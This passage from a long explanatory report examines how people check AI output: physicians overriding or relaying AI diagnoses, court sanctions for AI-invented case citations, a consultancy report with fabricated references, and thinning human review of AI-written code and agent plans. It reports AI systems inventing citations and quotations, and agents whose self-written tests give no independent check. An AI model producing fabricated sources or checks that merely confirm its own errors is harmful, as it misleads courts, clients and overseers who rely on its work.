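The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at colonoscopies that physicians did without such software, before and after their hospitals began using it for others. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which they found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may account for some of the drop. *Ethical and Legal Implications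 of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* adds that nobody yet knows whether the drop reflects changes in where physicians look or in how well they concentrate.

A larger prospective trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often the physicians found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

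| Physicians | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced physicians found more polyps with the software. Their detection rate afterwards looked higher than at the start, but the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which physician did each colonoscopy.

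The trial makes a large loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule it out. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced physicians did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced physicians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

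Learning with AI might even improve physicians' skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with detection software later did better colonoscopies on their own, though the study was retrospective and included only six physicians.

Applying any of these results to diagnosis by chatbot would be risky. A physician who uses detection software still steers the camera and watches the whole video, and so keeps practising. Someone who reads a finished diagnosis can skip the reasoning altogether, which is closer to the situation Bainbridge worried about.

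### The case for relaying the AI's answer unaltered

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argues that having physicians try to catch the AI's errors could soon do more harm than good. They expect that once the AI alone is consistently better than the physician alone, physicians who step in to correct it will make care worse on average.

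*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments across many fields, in which combining people with AI improved results where the people had been better than the AI and worsened them where the AI had been better. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. In another trial it cites, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

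The logic is sound, and the earlier arithmetic shows why. As before, let *e* be the share of AI answers that are wrong, *d* the chance that the physician rejects a wrong one and *f* the chance that the physician rejects a right one. A physician who rejects an answer must also supply another, so let *c* be the chance that the replacement for a wrong answer is right. If each case has one right answer, overriding the AI improves accuracy only when

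*e* × *d* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a physician who reviews its answers improves overall accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. As the AI improves, a physician whose judgment stays the same will at some point start to reduce overall accuracy.

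The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study imply that its physicians were already past that point. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. The physicians ended up right in 31 of the 92, but wrong in 67 of the 644. They were about three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but to match CORA's accuracy they needed to be seven times as likely. If they had passed on CORA's answer every time, 87.5% of the answers would have been right instead of 82.6%.

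When no citation seemed to support CORA, the physicians kept 23 of their 25 right answers, but they also kept 33 wrong answers that CORA would have corrected. When a citation did seem to support CORA in a disagreement, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so switching was usually the better choice, even though it sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

A policy of having dermatologists relay whatever CORA produces needs evidence that CORA is more accurate than they are for the kind of patient in question. A good average on exam questions doesn't provide that evidence. The researchers used only questions for which the search had found enough material, less than half of the original set. They also tested the assistant without physicians on open-ended questions from recent case reports, which the model could not have seen in training, and the version that the physicians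 had used was right 62% of the time. No physicians answered those questions, so it is unclear who would have done better.

Physicians in a clinic may also have information that the AI lacks. They can see that a patient looks much sicker than the blood tests suggest, or learn from a relative that the patient stopped taking the pills. In most of these experiments, the physician and the AI had the same text, so the physician had only their own judgment as grounds for overriding the AI. Overrides in a clinic that draw on extra information should be correct more often, although it might be better still to give the AI that information and ask again.

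Some of the essay's comparisons are lopsided too. In one, an AI system diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Co-authors Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla have a financial interest in the conclusion, since Neal runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. The insulin trial is probably the most persuasive example, because it involved real patients and blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was wrong.

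Physicians' organisations disagree with the essay. The head of the American Medical Association told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution, drawing on medicine's decades of work on improving the quality of care. That work distinguishes doing the right things from achieving better results for patients, and most studies of AI diagnosis measure only whether the right things were done.

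### Trials of physicians and AI working together

Early results supported the essay's position. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians difficult cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, though in only three runs, with prompts the researchers had carefully prepared.

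Physicians have since done better with AI designed to work with them. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians use a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted it. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, as the paper gives different figures in different places. The difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it was not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 responses, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

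The physicians who answered before consulting the AI may not have got an independent second opinion, because they pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A physician who wants an independent check should probably leave their own diagnosis out of the first message.

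Wu and colleagues' randomised study is more recent and used a stronger model. In it, 101 American physicians wrote management plans in 2026 for cases that generalists had referred to specialists. The plans covered tests, drugs, counselling and follow-up. The physicians scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but lower than the best models alone. Many hardly used the AI, and those who did use it averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. They also left many of its good recommendations out of their plans.

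Wu and colleagues calculate that if these physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's advice as they had used it. This is because the physicians and the AI had left out different things. Answers can't be combined this way when two people name different diagnoses and one of them has to be wrong. The scoring also ignored cost, and patients might not want every extra test.

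Relaying the AI's plan by itself can put patients at risk. In the same study, Wu and colleagues tested 24 AI systems and found that following their advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, the kind of error a reader is least likely to notice. But doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so for a patient who cannot get a specialist's opinion, even an incomplete plan may be much better than none.

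On this evidence, a physician should be more reluctant to remove a good AI system's recommendations than to add to them. When the physician and the AI disagree about a diagnosis, it makes sense to look for information that neither has used yet, such as the result of another test. If there is none, and the AI has a better record on similar patients, the physician should probably go with the AI.

### What malpractice law rewards

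Malpractice law gives physicians a different incentive. Courts generally ask whether a physician gave the care that a reasonably competent physician would have given in the same circumstances, and an AI's recommendation doesn't settle that question. A physician who departs from ordinary practice on wrong AI advice and harms the patient may well be liable. One who rejects correct but unusual advice and keeps to ordinary practice will usually be safer in court, even if the patient does worse. This may change as consulting AI becomes part of ordinary practice, because ignoring its advice will then be harder to defend.

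Wu and colleagues observe that developers currently expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. If a hospital told its physicians to relay the AI's diagnoses unaltered but left them liable for the errors, it would be putting them in a moral crumple zone. If the hospital adopts such a policy because the AI is more accurate, the hospital or the developer should take responsibility for the AI's errors.

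## Lawyers and consultants who put their names to AI text

Unlike physicians, who can take an AI's advice without telling anyone, lawyers have to sign what they file in court. In American federal courts, they promise by signing that they have looked into the contents.

### What a signature on a court filing certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted by Counsel Stack, anyone who signs or files a paper, or later argues for it, certifies mainly that the law supports its legal arguments and that evidence supports its factual claims. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so they vouch for having made an inquiry as well as for the brief. A judge who receives the brief can assume, in Hardwig's terms, that the chain of trust ends with a lawyer who has read the cases.

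Under Judge Kearney's ruling in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (2026), a federal case in Pennsylvania, signers must at least read the authorities they cite. A careless signer breaks the rule even without meaning to deceive anyone, and the duty stays with the signer however the firm divides the work.

There is a practical reason not to let lawyers delegate the duty. If a lawyer could meet it by asking a colleague to check, the colleague could ask someone else, and everyone involved could honestly say they thought another person had done it. The same reasoning applies to delegating to a machine. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that an attorney is responsible for the authorities in a brief regardless of how they got there.

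England has no single equivalent of Rule 11. Professional codes forbid barristers and solicitors from misleading a court or making submissions that are not properly arguable, and the High Court can summon lawyers to explain themselves.

### From Mata v. Avianca to more than 2,000 decisions

The first famous case of this kind was Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in June 2023. A passenger was suing an airline over an injury from a serving cart, and one of his lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief. That lawyer was not admitted to the federal court, so a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes, but this was not an independent check because it came from the same tool that had supplied the case.

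At least six of the decisions the passenger's lawyers cited did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers handed in what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. His main complaint was that they had stood by the cases after the other side challenged them.

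The leading English ruling is Ayinde v Haringey, from June 2025. A barrister in a housing claim had cited five cases that did not exist, and her side had dismissed the council's questions about them as minor citation errors. The High Court concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it. It referred her to her regulator and said that lawyers who research with AI have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources. It also said that heads of chambers and managing partners should take practical steps, because guidance alone had not been enough.

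The court dealt with a second case in the same judgment, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank. Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI, and the solicitor had relied on it, even though the client was less able to check the law and knowing it was the solicitor's job.

By late November 2026 Charlotin's count had reached 2,334 decisions worldwide, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database in October and broke down its 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), who keeps a separate list for Britain, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases.

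### Two signatures and no reader

Lifetime Well shows how several people can work on a brief without any of them reading the cases it cites. An online retailer had three business days to respond to a lawsuit in Pennsylvania. Its New York lawyer gave the work to a new law clerk, who had graduated that year, with instructions to confirm every citation. The clerk used AI research tools from LexisNexis, an established legal publisher. The New York lawyer signed the brief without checking the citations. So did the *local counsel*, a lawyer admitted to the Pennsylvania court who had sworn to take responsibility for the New York lawyer's filings.

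The brief contained eight false citations, including wrong quotations and cases that did not support the points they were cited for. Kearney's staff found them, and he waited to see what the other side would do. The other side had good reason to look for mistakes, but it flagged only one false quotation.

The local lawyer was relying on the New York lawyer, who was relying on the clerk. Their two signatures therefore gave the judge almost no information about the citations, even though they looked like two independent checks.

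The New York lawyer fired the clerk, and Kearney criticised her for not training the clerk instead. Kearney fined her but not the local lawyer, who had accepted responsibility, taken a course, and arranged to receive future filings 48 hours before the deadline with a copy of every authority. That arrangement is probably more useful than a fine, since it gives him the time and documents he needs to check the filings.

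A Delaware case in November 2026 ended similarly. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found three attorneys in breach of professional conduct rules over authorities that AI had invented. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two but did not fine the third, a local counsel who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

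Other judges have been harder on people who sign someone else's work. Kearney describes a case in which the lawyer who used ChatGPT paid $3,000, while the co-counsel who signed without their firm's usual checks paid $10,000. In another, the judge fined the drafting lawyer $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined two supervisors $1,000 each. In Kansas, a judge sanctioned four lawyers over citations that one of them had got from ChatGPT, holding his partners and local counsel responsible too (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026).

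There is a case for sparing a local lawyer who gets a brief an hour before the deadline and is honest about it afterwards. But he isn't in a moral crumple zone, because he could have refused to sign or asked the court for more time. If local lawyers come to expect leniency, they will risk little by signing briefs they haven't read. The court also relies on them in particular because they, unlike the outside lawyers, are members of its bar.

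### When both sides do it

The opposing lawyers are normally the best independent check on a brief, since they benefit from finding its mistakes. On 8 June 2026, in Withers v. City of Aberdeen, the federal judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a contract dispute in Mississippi for citing material that AI had invented. The fines totaled about $8,000 and depended on whether each lawyer had acted in bad faith or been careless. *A Pox On Everyone's House* (Embry, 2026) reports that she also disqualified all four attorneys, so the clients, who were the least able to check the filings, lost the lawyers they had chosen.

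When neither side reads its own cases, the judge and the judge's staff have to catch the errors, and they may be using AI as well. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order by another Mississippi judge and reassigned the case. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the judge's orders also contained invented quotations and a nonexistent case. A judge's order carries more weight than a lawyer's brief, and the people it binds usually have to appeal to get it corrected.

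### Real cases with invented meanings

Anyone with access to a case database can discover that a case doesn't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. An invented quotation takes a little longer to catch, because someone has to open the opinion and search for the words. But a brief can also cite a real case for something the court never decided, and to catch that, someone has to read the opinion and understand what the court did decide, which may depend on the facts or on later rulings.

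These errors were there from the start. In Mata, which people remember for its invented cases, Charlotin also counts seven misrepresentations of case law.

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) deals with a brief that the plaintiffs' lawyer had used AI to revise. Lori Will is a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes. The defendants pointed out that the brief contained invented quotations and legal principles. The next day the lawyer filed a corrected version, which dropped the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law.

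According to one of these statements, Delaware courts recognise that people who run a company almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. The brief cited a real 2002 case for this, but the case is about using company money for personal benefit, and the principle appears nowhere in it. The correction, which removed the quotation marks, made the error harder to catch, because readers could no longer just search the opinion for the words and had to work out whether the statement was a fair summary. The lawyer was right when he later insisted that the authorities were real, but wrong that they supported his arguments. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they took a passage on the right topic as support for an answer.

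Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was testing an AI search tool for the firm. He had left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and at first he blamed the paralegal's check. Will ordered him to personally pay $2,500. She didn't require him to take an AI ethics course, because he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own.

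Delaware's rule makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Will found that they were here, because the firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The ruling usefully gives other firms a reason to adopt such policies. But a firm that can escape liability by having a policy has less reason to find out whether its lawyers follow it, which it would probably want to know if it had to pay regardless.

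Some of the newer rules seem to address both invented authorities and errors about real ones. Florida now requires anyone who signs a court filing to confirm that every cited authority exists and is accurately cited, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). Brinsa describes a New York bill that would make it misconduct for judges to rely knowingly or recklessly on invented authorities or materially false descriptions of real decisions in their rulings.

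### Which of these people could not check

What a person could have caught depends on the kind of error:

| Person | Could they find out whether a case exists? | Could they judge what a real case means? |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Yes, if they saw the brief in time | Rarely |
| Person representing themselves | Yes | Often not |
| Paralegal or new law clerk | Yes | Sometimes |
| Local counsel given the brief at the last minute | At least for some of the cases | Yes, but not in the time |
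| Lawyer in charge of the brief | Yes | Yes |
| Opposing lawyers and the judge | Yes | Yes |

Nearly everyone could have caught the invented cases, including the people representing themselves. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, a man without a lawyer used AI to prepare a motion that cited some cases that did not exist and others that did not support his claims (Will, 2025). According to Morris James' *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), he wrongly insisted that he had confirmed every citation. He could have looked up the invented cases, so it is fair to blame him for those. It is harder to blame him for misreading the real ones, though he could have told the court that he was unsure about them. Rule 11 also covers people without lawyers, but what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances.

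The lawyers in charge could have caught both kinds of error, but several blamed someone junior when the errors came out. The New York lawyer in Lifetime Well blamed her clerk, the Delaware lawyer blamed a paralegal, and Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern. A rule against delegating the duty therefore also stops senior lawyers from passing the blame to the people least able to refuse the work.

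A lawyer may also relay AI output without meaning to use AI. In autumn 2026 an English crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the case came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory. She could have checked the case like any other, but a warning about chatbots might not have prompted her to do so.

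Checking AI text sometimes requires knowledge other than legal skill. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case. The officer asked for a personal statement that would win the highest sentence and make a judge weep. No database could show whether the resulting statement was accurate, because only the mother knew what she had felt.

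### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around Mata would keep lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) he looked back on that hope as naive. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Many more lawyers were using AI by then, so the error rate could have fallen while the number of errors rose. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In one Californian county, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints that showed AI assistance rose roughly sevenfold, from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. The recorded cases involving lawyers grew about 26-fold over the same period. One county is a poor guide to the country, and judges and opponents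 have surely become better at spotting invented cases. Still, there is no sign in these figures that lawyers who use AI became more careful.

The number of cases may be falling. Charlotin has logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, according to Robert, and only 117 so far from the fourth. Some of this decline will probably disappear as he adds older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, so at least 33 of the new entries date from before October. But he also added cases more slowly in that period, at about 3.4 a day compared with 5 a day between mid-May and early October, which suggests that part of the decline is real.

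Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, fewer invented cases reach the courts because the models invent fewer, and lawyers may be checking no more than before. One could test this with his database, which distinguishes invented cases from misrepresented ones. More careful lawyers should produce fewer of both, while better models might reduce invented cases faster than misrepresented ones. The test would be rough, though, because courts are much less likely to notice a misrepresented case.

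Fines may well have done little. In the American lawyer cases with a recorded amount, the median was $3,000, including awards of legal fees. Suppose a lawyer working for a fixed fee needs four hours to read the cases in a brief, and could earn $300 an hour on other work. Checking then costs $1,200. If skipping it carries a 5% chance of a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is only $150. Lawyers also risk their reputation and sometimes their licence, which probably matter more to most of them. But a lawyer who doesn't expect to find an error won't think much about the penalty, and in the laboratory experiments accountability did not reliably make people check.

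Sanctions may do more to make lawyers own up. A federal appeals court fined one lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Another federal appeals court suspended two lawyers for six months and said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI. This seems a sensible use of penalties, since a prompt admission lets the judge avoid relying on the false authority.

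Nobody knows how many errors the courts miss. In a Mississippi case from December 2025, according to Charlotin's database, the judge identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, even though the lawyers had attended training. The judge ordered an audit of all their past filings. Courts could learn much more by auditing a random sample of everyone's filings, because a count of the errors people caught doesn't show what share of all errors they caught.

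### A consulting firm's name in place of a check

Consultants' reports get less scrutiny than court filings. No opposing side has an interest in finding their mistakes, and the client often commissioned the report because it lacked the time or expertise to do the work itself.

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report on a system that automates penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book attributed to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report also contained other invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

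Rudge told journalists. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

Rudge caught the error because he knew the field well enough to find the title odd. But looking up the book required no expertise, and the department's staff or Deloitte's could have done it before publication. The firm's name probably made this seem unnecessary. That would have been reasonable if the report's writers had read their sources, since Deloitte had built its reputation on many years of such work. Once the firm starts producing reports with AI, that reputation becomes weaker evidence that they are reliable, just as an AI system's record does after its developer retrains it.

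The department may have been right that the recommendations still held. If Deloitte's staff had tested the software and interviewed officials themselves, an invented book in the footnotes would not change what they found. But references also help readers judge whether the writers know the subject, and readers who find invented ones have good reason to doubt the parts they can't check. A refund compensates the department for some of this, but it doesn't help a jobseeker who loses a payment because of a mistake that a better review would have caught.

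Such reports continued after the Australian episode. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, describes AI hallucinations in a report on AI by KPMG, another of the largest accounting and consulting firms. Hale also relays a warning from GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, about the rise of invented citations.

A client needs to know whether a report is right, and detecting AI text doesn't show that. Detection is also unreliable. In the Stanford study, changing one setting on a detector raised the share of sampled complaints it flagged as AI-written from roughly 10% to roughly 98%.

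Looking up a sample of the references would work better. If one in ten is invented, a client who looks up 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one invented reference. The work needs no expertise and might take an hour or two, which is little effort for a client paying a fee of A$440,000. A client who finds an invented reference can then send the whole report back.

This test will catch fewer bad reports as AI models stop inventing sources. Even if all 20 references are genuine, the report could still misdescribe every one of them, and the client would need someone who can read and understand the sources to find that out.

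## Programs and proofs that outrun human reading

Software companies usually have programmers who read one another's code before it goes into the product, whereas a client who buys a consultant's report often has nobody who can check it against its sources. But AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, now write code faster than programmers can read it.

### How a change gets into a program

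To change a shared program, a programmer edits a separate copy and then opens a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to accept the change into the main version. The request shows every line added or removed. Automated tests run the changed program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A reviewer, usually another programmer on the same project, reads the lines, comments on anything that looks wrong, and finally approves the request. Somebody then merges the change into the main version. If the change causes trouble later, a programmer can *revert* (undo) it.

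Reviewers can approve code with one click, whether or not they have read it. But they write the same kind of code themselves, so they have much the same advantage as a ship's plotter who used to take bearings.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, and the study covers 802 developers and 196,212 requests. The average developer opened 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI itself, since output was also rising across the company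 for other reasons.

The reviewing changed more than the writing:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent approval from a person | About 50% | About 50% |
| A review by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. For every 100 requests it had then, it later had 310. If the percentages in the table apply to both periods, people commented on 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they did more careful reviews in total. But the number of requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

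A reviewer who approves a request silently may have read it and found nothing wrong. But the typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. If the extra requests had as many flaws as the old ones, and the reviewer had read them as carefully, the comments should have doubled too. An AI reviewer may have caught some of the flaws first, though.

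Other companies' projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024. For other code, the figure was 46%. Some of that code probably involved AI that left no trace, but reviewers may also have had less time for everything.

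### What a flat revert rate can miss

Despite the reduced human review, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. They rightly read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps many of the lost human reviews would have caught few problems.

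But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Roughly,

share of changes reverted = share of merged changes that are faulty × chance that somebody notices the fault and undoes the change

Less thorough code review could let in more faults without raising the revert rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of merged changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of those, or 1% of all merged changes. If developers stopped reading one another's code, the faulty share might double to 4%. They would still revert 1% of all merged changes if they noticed and reverted only a quarter of the faulty ones.

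Some faults stay hidden for a long time. For example, a change might stop a program from deleting former customers' records. Nothing crashes and no customer complains, so nobody reverts the change until a regulator asks about the records. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss such defects, as well as code that works but will be hard to maintain. They also found that bug fixes per developer had grown about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. A company could find out by tracing each fix to the change that introduced the bug, which would be a better measure than counting reverts.

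### How developers supervise agents

Reading the finished change is only one way to supervise an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found three others: restricting what the agent may do before it starts, working out a plan with it, and watching it work and stepping in if it goes wrong. These can save a lot of reading. For example, a developer who forbids an agent to touch the payment system doesn't need to check that system for the agent's changes, provided that the restriction holds.

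The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which draws on the same interviews, reports that some treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the plan says the agent will leave old orders alone, a developer may approve it without checking whether the code does so. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, who had sought out heavy users, so the interviews show that these shortcuts exist but not how common they are.

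Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and an agent writes code that offers it only above £50. Tests with orders of £40 and £60 will pass, but customers who spend exactly £50 will pay for delivery. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have misread the rule both times and added a test that requires a delivery charge at £50. Like the Royal Majesty's autopilot, that test is not an independent check.

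Many reviewers now ask an AI system to explain code that an AI system wrote. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with interviews, 79% of developers had used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and 89% had checked whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid. The second figure is reassuring, but it covers only problems that the AI reported. A reviewer who reads only the parts of a change that the AI points to will miss a fault anywhere else (an omission error).

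Most of these developers could read the code if they had time, but some can't, because agents let people work in areas they don't know. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. They argue more generally that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills it requires, as Bainbridge predicted for people who monitor machines. If they are right, the company in He and colleagues' study may find it hard to return to careful human review, even if it hires more reviewers.

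### A counterexample anyone can check and a proof few can follow

Mathematicians have had to deal with the same imbalance between writing and reading, but some of their results are much easier to check than code. One is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length by means of polynomials. An example is

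*F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*)

Its Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Here it is 1 everywhere. The map can also be undone, since an output (*u*, *v*) comes from the input *y* = *v* and *x* = *u* − *v*². The conjecture, as the mathematician Terence Tao states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), is that another polynomial map can undo any such map whose determinant is a nonzero constant.

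On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false and gave a counterexample, a map in three variables that he had found with the AI model Fable. To check it, one calculates the map's Jacobian determinant, confirms that it is constant, and finds two inputs that produce the same output, which shows that the map has no inverse. A student with algebra software could do this in minutes. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day.

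Checking that the counterexample works doesn't explain why it has the form it does. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, shows that some simple properties account for which terms appear in the map, but it doesn't explain their coefficients. Mathematicians would like to know where the coefficients come from, but they can be sure the conjecture is false without knowing.

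Readers had no such quick way to check the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by hand. The conjecture concerns large systems of equations of the form *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ = *b*, where the numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. According to the conjecture, even finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. A proof has to rule out easy solutions in general, so readers can't confirm it by plugging in a few numbers.

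OpenAI published a proof in October 2026, together with 371 other results from an internal model. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reports that Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to follow without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. She then spent several weeks on it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of October she could explain the main ideas at a whiteboard. The internal model had needed an average of about three hours of computing per solved problem.

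Mathematicians had good reason to believe the proof even before Moshkovitz understood it, because OpenAI had also supplied a version that a computer could check. Not all of the 372 results came with such a version, and a sign error led to the retraction of a partial result on another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture.

### How a proof checker works

Having a computer check every step of a proof is known as *formal verification*. The most widely discussed program for this in 2026 is Lean. A small theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, is enough to show how it works:

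1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement in Lean's own language. A whole number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. The statement is that if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even.
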